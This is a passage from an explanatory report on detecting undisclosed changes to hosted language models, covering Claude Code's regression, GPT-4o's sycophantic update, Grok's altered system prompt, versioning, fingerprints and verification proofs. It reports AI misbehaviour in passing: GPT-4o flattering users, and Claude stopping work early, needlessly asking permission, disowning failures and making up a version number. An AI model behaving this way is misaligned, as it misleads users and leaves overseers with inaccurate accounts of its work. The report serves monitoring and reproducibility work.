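| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files it had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These measures need no answer key or extra requests, because the program writes the logs anyway. They also describe how the model works, which a pass rate can hide.

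InfoQ judged that the symptoms closely matched Anthropic's three causes, but the dates don't fit well. More than four-fifths of the fall in reads per edit had happened by the middle period. The ratio was already down to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, and the earliest change Anthropic lists came on 4 March, so something else must account for most of the decline.

The analysis estimates that the typical length of Claude's reasoning had fallen by 67% by late February. Cherny replied that adaptive thinking and the lower default effort could have contributed. Claude Code adopted adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to reason, on 9 February with the launch of Opus 4.6. The default effort was lowered in March, so of the two changes, only adaptive thinking could explain a fall in February.

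Cherny gave more direct evidence later, after reading five transcripts from a dissatisfied user. All the requests had asked for high effort. Adaptive thinking had produced no reasoning on the turns where Claude made things up, such as a software version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suggested switching adaptive thinking off. One user reported a huge improvement, but the user who had supplied the transcripts still got poor results after trying it. Anthropic's April account doesn't list adaptive thinking among the causes.

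The session files are still much weaker evidence than a re-run, because the tasks were different every week. In February the user ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project, and in March five to ten or more across ten projects. The ratio of reads to edits fell from 21.8 in the first, partial week to 6.3 in the second, before any of the changes that Anthropic or Cherny has named. Because the ratio can move that far for unknown reasons, it is only a rough guide to later falls.

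A script that caught Claude trying to stop early, ask permission or disown a failure fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. But its author wrote it in response to those incidents, adding each phrase it searched for after Claude had used it, so the lack of earlier detections may partly be because nobody was checking for this behaviour.

The analysis also links the decline to Anthropic's decision to hide Claude's reasoning from users, which took effect over a week in early March. Cherny replied that hiding the reasoning changed only the display. The data partly support this, since most of the estimated shortening came before any reasoning was hidden.

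The analysis also claims that Anthropic had begun to ration reasoning at busy times. Its evidence is that the longest hourly median reasoning length was 8.8 times the shortest after the reasoning was hidden, compared with 2.6 times before. But the two hours with the highest medians in the later period contain only 13 and 50 samples, and without them the ratio is again 2.6. Reasoning was also shorter outside working hours than during them, the opposite of what many users suspected.

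A customer who keeps such logs could build a regression test by saving a few dozen finished tasks, each with the exact state of the code at the start. When the logs look odd, she can run those tasks again and compare the new sessions with the old ones. She then pays for a re-run only when she has reason to, and because the tasks are the same, changes in her work can't explain any difference.

### GPT-4o and Grok

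OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o passed the company's tests but was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that together these changes weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

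The new version's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy.

Re-running an old mathematics or programming benchmark would probably have found nothing either. Comparing whole answers might have shown that the model had changed, but not that the change was harmful. A test that measures flattery directly, as SpiralBench does, would have been the most likely to reveal the problem, but it had to run in ChatGPT, where OpenAI had made the update.

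The tester would also have had to re-run the evaluation within days. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about a day. Users therefore had three configurations in less than a week. A tester who compared results from 20 April and 30 April would have tested the same model twice.

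OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and didn't announce it proactively. The company had already released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year, all under the same name. It has since promised to announce subtle changes too.

The Grok incident of May 2025 involved a change to the system prompt, not a new model. According to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat quotes, the prompt for Grok's reply bot on X was changed without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May to make the bot give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the edit had got around xAI's review process. In February, xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change when the chatbot briefly censored certain sources.

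A few unrelated questions posted to the bot on X might have exposed this fault at once, much sooner than a benchmark score would have. Like the stray Thai characters, the behaviour was so rare before the change that one or two examples were strong evidence that something had changed.

After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub. Comparing two versions of a prompt takes far less work than inferring an edit from the bot's behaviour, and it shows exactly what changed. But it works only if the published prompt is the one in use, and an employee who can bypass a review might also bypass publication. Published prompts also don't always show whether an edit caused a particular behaviour. When Grok went on to question the Holocaust death toll, xAI did not clarify whether the edit behind the May incident was responsible, according to The Decoder (2025).

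### Outages and drops in quality

Companies find outages much easier to explain. On 25 July 2026, many requests to ChatGPT, OpenAI's API and its programming tool Codex failed during two periods that together lasted less than an hour and a half. OpenAI (2026) traced the errors to an incompatible configuration update that disrupted an internal login service. Customers' programs received error messages, so customers didn't need an evaluation to notice the problem.

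A provider's first public notice of a quality problem may give few details. In *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), posted at 11:02 a.m. on 27 October, OpenAI named three affected parts of the API and said it was investigating a potential issue. The notice did not include the cause, the share of requests affected or a description of what had got worse.

Even a notice like that is useful to someone who has kept an old evaluation. She can run it while the suspected fault is still present and again after the company announces a fix. The two runs are then hours apart instead of months, so far fewer other changes could explain a low score during the incident and a normal one afterwards.

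### How far to trust complaints

Users noticed the faults of August 2025 and spring 2026 while Anthropic's evaluations were still missing them. Together, users cover many more tasks, accounts and routes than any benchmark, and they do things that testers seldom think of, such as leaving a session overnight. Willison concluded that the complaints about Claude Code had been "grounded in real problems".

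Anthropic says that in both cases it had trouble distinguishing the early reports from ordinary variation in feedback. This is hard because a fault that reaches few users barely raises total complaints. For example, if 1% of users complain on a normal day, and 3% of those affected by a fault do, then a fault that reaches 0.8% of users raises complaints by only 1.6%, which could easily be chance. A fault that reaches 16% of users raises them by 32%. Negative reports about Claude did spike on 29 August 2025, the day of the load-balancing change, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect the two.

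A lasting rise in complaints is therefore decent evidence that something has changed, and its date can help identify the cause. Individual complaints are less reliable, because a user may have moved on to harder tasks, received several bad answers by chance, or read that the model is getting worse and started watching for mistakes. These two cases also do not show how often complaints are right, because companies rarely publish detailed accounts of investigations that found nothing wrong.

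Users are worse at identifying causes. In April 2026 many suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged lowering the default effort but denied any connection with a shortage of computing power. Anthropic had fixed the reasoning bug six days before that article and published its explanation a week after it. Fortune reports that by then some users felt "gaslit" by the company's responses. Their suspicion that Anthropic was saving computing power remains unproven, but they were right that the problem went beyond a setting they could change back.

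Complaints are much stronger when they include records that others can check. In August 2026, ChatGPT user yuanzhe007 gave the time and ID of a request in *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch* (2026). The user had selected GPT-5.6 with extended thinking, but the server's response data listed the answering model as "gpt-5-5-mini". ChatGPT had not notified the user of reaching a limit or of a change in model. In *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* (2026), another user reported that the app still labelled such answers "5.6 Sol used", and someone replied that a team was looking into it.

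An earlier complaint, *GPT-5.5 thinking silently routed to 5.4 for 8 days*, relies on the same kind of record. The user's exported conversation data listed GPT-5.5 as the default model and GPT-5.4 as the model that answered every message. In that case, the app's own label also showed GPT-5.4.

These posts don't establish how many people were affected or why. The field could reflect a fault, a trial on a few accounts or an undisclosed limit, and the users who posted could only guess exactly what it meant. But a tester can check the field with one request, while comparing scores takes hundreds. She should save the field with every answer and still run her own questions, because the provider writes the label and, in the August case, the server data and the app named different models.

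## What version names, changelogs and retirement dates guarantee

A provider labels its own answers and also publishes rules on which model names stay fixed, which ones move to newer versions, and when it will retire old versions. A tester who reads these rules first knows which name to test and what a change in the results could mean. Sometimes she finds that the provider announced the change months earlier.

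### Snapshots and aliases

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer snapshots but promise different things. OpenAI says a snapshot lets customers lock in one version of a model "so that performance and behavior remain consistent". According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company "does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID".

OpenAI promises consistent results, which are what customers care about, but doesn't define how much variation still counts as consistent. Anthropic's promise about weights is more exact, but outsiders can't see the weights to check it. It also doesn't cover the request router, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic, which Anthropic says can all change. At least two of the three bugs of August 2025 were in those parts. If a customer notices odd behaviour under a stable name, Anthropic says, "an infrastructure update is the most likely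 cause". A re-run that finds a change under a Claude snapshot's name is therefore not evidence that Anthropic has changed the weights.

A date in the name used to distinguish most snapshots from aliases, but it no longer does. At Anthropic, "claude-opus-4-5" is an alias for a dated snapshot, while "claude-opus-4-6" is itself a snapshot and will always refer to the same model. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra only one name, "gpt-6-astra", and lists it as the default snapshot without saying whether it could later point to a newer version. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) shows that the company has redirected undated names before. On 13 January it pointed "gpt-realtime-mini" and several others at snapshots from December 2025, and listed the older snapshots for customers who still needed them.

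Some aliases are designed to change models often. "chat-latest" follows the model that ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI introduced it on 5 May 2026 and updated it five times by 24 November, at intervals of 23 to 62 days. The 28 May update coincided with a new version of GPT-5.5 Instant, which, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), gave fewer overlong answers and used fewer bullet points. OpenAI recommends other models for production use. OpenAI calls "chat-latest" a snapshot in its changelog, so testers have to read the description as well as the label.

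The exact day an alias moves can also be uncertain. Anthropic said in an older edition of its *Models overview* that it typically moved aliases within a week of releasing a new snapshot. If an evaluation called an alias during that week, the release date alone doesn't establish which version it reached.

In late 2025, Google told users of its Gemini API that stable models usually don't change, a weaker commitment than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. It also promised two weeks' notice by email before pointing a name ending in "latest" to a different model. Even a dated Google name was not always fixed. In May 2025, Google began sending requests for the March preview, "gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25", to the 6 May version.

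### What can change under a fixed name

OpenAI's changelog for 2026 includes several changes that affected existing services without altering any model's name:

| Date | Change | What a re-run had to include |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Two image models stopped ignoring requests for low fidelity | Image edits with fidelity set to low |
| 3 February | Faster serving software sped up GPT-5.2 by about 40% | Response times, or a very sensitive test of outputs |
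| 25 September | A fix to image encoding improved GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Questions with images |
| 30 October | The Agents API began to condense long conversations in the background by default | Long agent sessions with default settings |

When OpenAI announced the faster serving software in February, it said that the weights were unchanged but made no such claim about the outputs. New serving software may add numbers in a different order, which can shift the logprobs slightly. A logprob monitor might therefore have detected a change that day while a benchmark showed none, without contradicting OpenAI's statement.

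The September fix came three days after OpenAI released the two models, so any image score published in those three days came from a faulty service. OpenAI recommended "rerunning your evaluations". In March, after a smaller fix to GPT-5.4's image encoder, it had told customers they didn't need to do anything. Few customers would want OpenAI to leave such a bug unfixed for consistency, but a researcher comparing scores needs the date of the fix.

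The January bug shows that even a careful record of settings can be wrong. Before the fix, a tester who requested low fidelity and logged "low" was testing high fidelity instead.

Filters and routing can also change while a model's name stays the same. OpenAI runs a separate check for misaligned behaviour during some of GPT-6 Astra's work as an agent, and this check can stop a conversation for review. If OpenAI made the check stricter, the model would finish fewer tasks in a long evaluation even though its weights were the same. Customers can choose between service tiers, which differ in speed and price, but OpenAI warns that a different tier may handle the request. It reports the actual tier in the response, so a tester can save it and check whether slow or odd results come from one tier.

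The promises about snapshots apply to model names in the API, so a company can still change the system prompt or the default effort level in its own app, as Anthropic did with Claude Code.

### Changes that providers announce and users miss

On 29 January 2026 the hosting company Together AI announced in its changelog that it was redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. The replacement has about twice as many weights, and *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* calls it an "entirely different" model. Six days earlier, the company had announced a redirect from DeepSeek-V3-0324 to DeepSeek-V3.1.

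Programs that requested the old Mistral model kept working and got answers from the new one. Together AI had disclosed the change in its changelog, but customers who didn't read it were no better informed than if the change had been secret. The researchers whose monitor detected the switch could explain the alarm only because the changelog was public.

A redirect sends requests for a retired model to a newer one, so customers avoid an outage. When Anthropic retires a model, requests for it fail with an error, so the application stops and someone has to investigate. The error is worse for a shop whose customer service depends on the model, but better for an evaluation, because a redirect can lead the tester to record the new model's results under the old model's name. The new, larger model may well score higher, and a regression test that reports only falling scores would then not flag the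 change, even if the new model handled the customer's tuned prompts quite differently.

Relevant announcements are easy to miss among the others. OpenAI's changelog has 28 entries for October and November 2026. Most are about new features, and two are about "chat-latest" now pointing to a different model. A developer can have a script save the changelog every day and search it for the model names her application uses.

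After an alarm, the tester should check the changelog, release notes, status page and her email for the days around it before she calls the change unannounced. The monitoring studies count detected changes, at least one of which was public, so their totals are not counts of unannounced changes.

### Backend identifiers

In 2023 OpenAI gave developers a more direct way to notice changes in its servers by introducing the system fingerprint, an identifier for "the current combination of model weights, infrastructure, and other configuration options". In May 2026 OpenAI still documented it as an ordinary optional part of each response. The company has since deprecated it, but still refers developers to it for monitoring the backend in its description of the seed parameter. Testers should save the fingerprint while it is available but not build a monitoring system that depends on it.

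The fingerprint was never a simple version number. In *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports sending four requests to the snapshot "gpt-3.5-turbo-0125" and getting one fingerprint for three of the answers and a different one for the fourth. So OpenAI was probably running at least two configurations at once, and a new fingerprint might only mean that a request had reached a different group of machines.

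A tester can allow for multiple configurations by comparing sets of fingerprints. If one configuration handles a quarter of the traffic, four requests will miss it 32% of the time (0.75⁴), but 20 requests only 0.3% of the time. An unfamiliar fingerprint that first appears after a month of 20 requests a day is much better evidence of a change than one that first appears on the second day.

The forum test also suggests that fingerprints could help check which snapshot an alias points to. The alias "gpt-3.5-turbo" returned the same two fingerprints as the dated snapshot, as expected if the alias pointed to it.

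Companies that host open-weight models can provide fingerprints too, for example by using vLLM, open-source software for running models on servers. By default, vLLM builds a fingerprint from its own version number, the way the model is split across chips, and part of a hash that covers the model's identity and quantisation settings. If a host changed the quantisation settings to save memory, the fingerprint should change. But the host can replace the fingerprint with any text or leave it out, so it only helps customers catch changes that the host hasn't tried to hide.

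### When the old version is gone

A snapshot may never change, but it is often available for little more than a year. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and the *Model Support Policy* of DigitalOcean, a cloud company that hosts other developers' models, set out how much warning customers get before a model is retired.

| Provider and type of model | Minimum notice before retirement |
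|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available models | 6 months |
| OpenAI, specialised variants, such as chat versions | 3 months |
| OpenAI, previews | Possibly as little as 2 weeks |
| Anthropic, publicly released models | 60 days |
| DigitalOcean, standard policy | 14 days |

OpenAI can shorten its notice periods for safety or legal reasons. Anthropic's general minimum notice period used to be longer; an older edition of its *Model Deprecations* set it at six months. Anthropic gave 189 days' notice before retiring Claude Opus 3 in January 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, due to be retired in January 2027, will get 60 days.

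Once a snapshot is gone, nobody can ask it a new question. Narayanan and Kapoor could check their suspicion about the all-prime test only because both versions of GPT-4 were still available to answer questions about composite numbers. OpenAI has since shut down the March 2023 version and scheduled the June version's shutdown for 23 October 2026. It shut down both versions of GPT-3.5 from the original study in 2024. A critic with the same suspicion now could only reread the old answers, which in the original dataset are all about primes.

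The behaviour of the "gpt-5-chat-latest" endpoint roughly reversed between August and October 2025, and the endpoint closed in July 2026. The August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 is due to shut down on 11 December 2026.

Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. It acknowledges that retiring models deprives researchers of ones they need for comparisons. It has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models and hopes to make past models available again, but has set no date.

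A tester can sometimes reach an old model in other ways. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity to a developer who needs a model after its shutdown. Amazon Bedrock sets its own retirement dates for Claude models, so a version may still run there after Anthropic removes it from its own API, although the serving stack will be different. A tester can also download an open-weight model and run it herself, as customers could still do after Together AI moved them off the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

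A provider can remove a setting while the model is still available. Anthropic removed temperature from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, and requests to that version fail if they include it. Claude Opus 4.6 still accepts a temperature through earlier API versions, so anyone repeating a test of that model at temperature 0 has to request an earlier API version as well as the old model.

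### What to store before retirement

With good records, a tester can still regrade a retired model's answers and compare them with a newer model's. Besides the test conditions listed earlier, she should save:

- every raw answer, including repeated answers to the same question
- logprobs, if the provider returns them
- the model name, fingerprint, service tier and request ID in each response, with the time
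- the version of the API
- answers to a broad set of extra prompts, for questions that nobody has thought of yet
- copies of the provider's documentation and changelog, since these change too

She should keep all this outside the provider's systems. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that its platform for building and running evaluations would make stored evaluations read-only on 31 October and close on 30 November. It set the same closing date for prompts that customers had saved on its servers for reuse.

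The notice period is also the last chance to run the old model and its replacement side by side. If the tester sends both models the same questions on the same day and grades the answers together, she avoids most of the problems of comparing results from different dates. She should set the reasoning effort explicitly, because defaults differ between versions. GPT-5 reasons at medium effort by default, while GPT-5.1 doesn't reason unless the user turns reasoning on.

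Side-by-side runs can also keep a long record going when the questions have to change. Suppose that models eventually answer nearly every old question correctly, so the tester writes a harder set. She can compare model A with model B on the old set, then B with C on the new one, and add the two differences. This assumes that a point means about the same on both sets, which is rarely quite true. The errors also accumulate. If each comparison has an independent standard error of 1.6 points, a chain of k comparisons has

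SE = 1.6 × √k

Three links give 2.8 points. A direct comparison using stored answers to the same questions is better whenever it's possible.

### Proof that a particular model answered

With all the methods so far, a customer either infers a change from the model's behaviour or relies on what the provider reports. The customer could get stronger evidence with the provider's help.

Zero-knowledge proofs let someone prove that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the private numbers in it. The provider of a hosted model would first publish a commitment, a short string that ties it to one set of weights. It would then attach a proof to an answer, and the customer could check that those weights had produced the answer without seeing the weights. According to Chauvin and colleagues, the zkLLM system can do this, but a proof for a model with 13 billion weights takes several minutes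 to generate and is about 200 kilobytes. At five minutes each, proofs for a 400-question benchmark would take more than 33 hours of computing.

Spot checks would require fewer proofs. The provider could commit to every answer and then prove only those the customer picked at random. If another model had produced 10% of the answers, 44 random checks would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9⁴⁴), and the provider could not produce a valid proof for that answer.

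TOPLOC needs much less computation. The provider stores a compact summary of numbers that the model computes while producing its answer, and a checker with the same weights recomputes those numbers and compares them. The summary uses locality-sensitive hashing, which gives similar results for similar inputs, so it can tolerate small rounding differences between machines that would completely change an ordinary hash. The TOPLOC paper reports a summary size of 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 kilobytes for a 1,000-token answer.

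The check requires the model's weights, which are publicly available for an open-weight model. For a closed model, the provider would have to trust an auditor with a copy of the weights or let the auditor run the check on the provider's computers.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* also mentions Token-DiFR, a 2025 method that compares the tokens in an answer with those of a trusted reference. The tested model and the reference must use the same random seed or run at temperature 0. Token-DiFR checks the chosen tokens themselves, so it should be better at exposing a sampling fault like the one that made Claude drop its most likely token. Customers of the newest closed models can't set up this comparison without the provider's help, because they control neither the seed nor the temperature.

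Some server chips can sign a statement of which software they have loaded, which is called remote attestation. It can cover the serving software as well as the weights. Every legitimate update would change the signed statement, so customers would need a published list of approved versions, which would itself disclose the updates.

A proof about weights would cover only the part of the service that Anthropic already promises to keep fixed. It wouldn't reveal an edited system prompt or a stricter filter unless it covered those too. Many of the incidents that companies have explained came from these other parts of the service, so customers would still need to test the whole service.

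### What the law requires

The law requires some disclosure of changes, but probably not of most small ones. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to document each model, to update the document when its information changes, including for new versions of the same model, and to keep old versions of the document for ten years. They provide much of this information to regulators on request and some of it to companies that build on the model, but they don't have to announce every change publicly.

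For the most capable models, the code also requires signatories to update their report to regulators when they have reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds. Further training that materially changed the model's abilities could trigger this duty, but a new default setting usually wouldn't.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the largest models to publish a report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't set a numerical threshold for this, but large developers have to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide. An ordinary software update or an edited line in a system prompt would probably not require a report, even if it broke a customer's application.

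An outside tester can't assume a model is unchanged because no legal notice was given. An auditor who needs to know about smaller changes would do better to have a contract that requires the provider to disclose them and lists the layers this requirement covers.

### How much notice to give

Providers have good reasons to make some changes quickly. Chauvin and colleagues mention new jailbreaks, improvements in performance and updates to a model's behaviour. A company that finds a way round its safety filter shouldn't wait two weeks to block it, and describing the fix in detail might help attackers find another. Providers also change their servers so often that few customers would read a separate announcement for each change.

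These arguments are stronger against advance notice and technical detail than against any disclosure at all. Chauvin and colleagues argue that providers should disclose any systematic change that affects outputs, because such changes can make research impossible to reproduce. A developer whose program has started to fail also needs to know whether to look for the fault in her own code.

A provider could publish the time of each change, the models affected and the layer changed, while leaving out the details of security fixes. An attacker would learn very little from "Safety filter updated, 14:00 UTC", but the notice could save a tester days of work. If the list were machine-readable, customers could automatically match its entries to their own alarms.

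When providers plan a change to the model itself, they can also keep the old version available for a while, much as Li and Rainer recommended backward-compatible updates for search engines. OpenAI did this in January 2026 when it moved its audio aliases to newer snapshots and listed the earlier ones. Customers who wanted the improvement got it automatically, and those in the middle of a study could continue by switching to the old snapshot's name.
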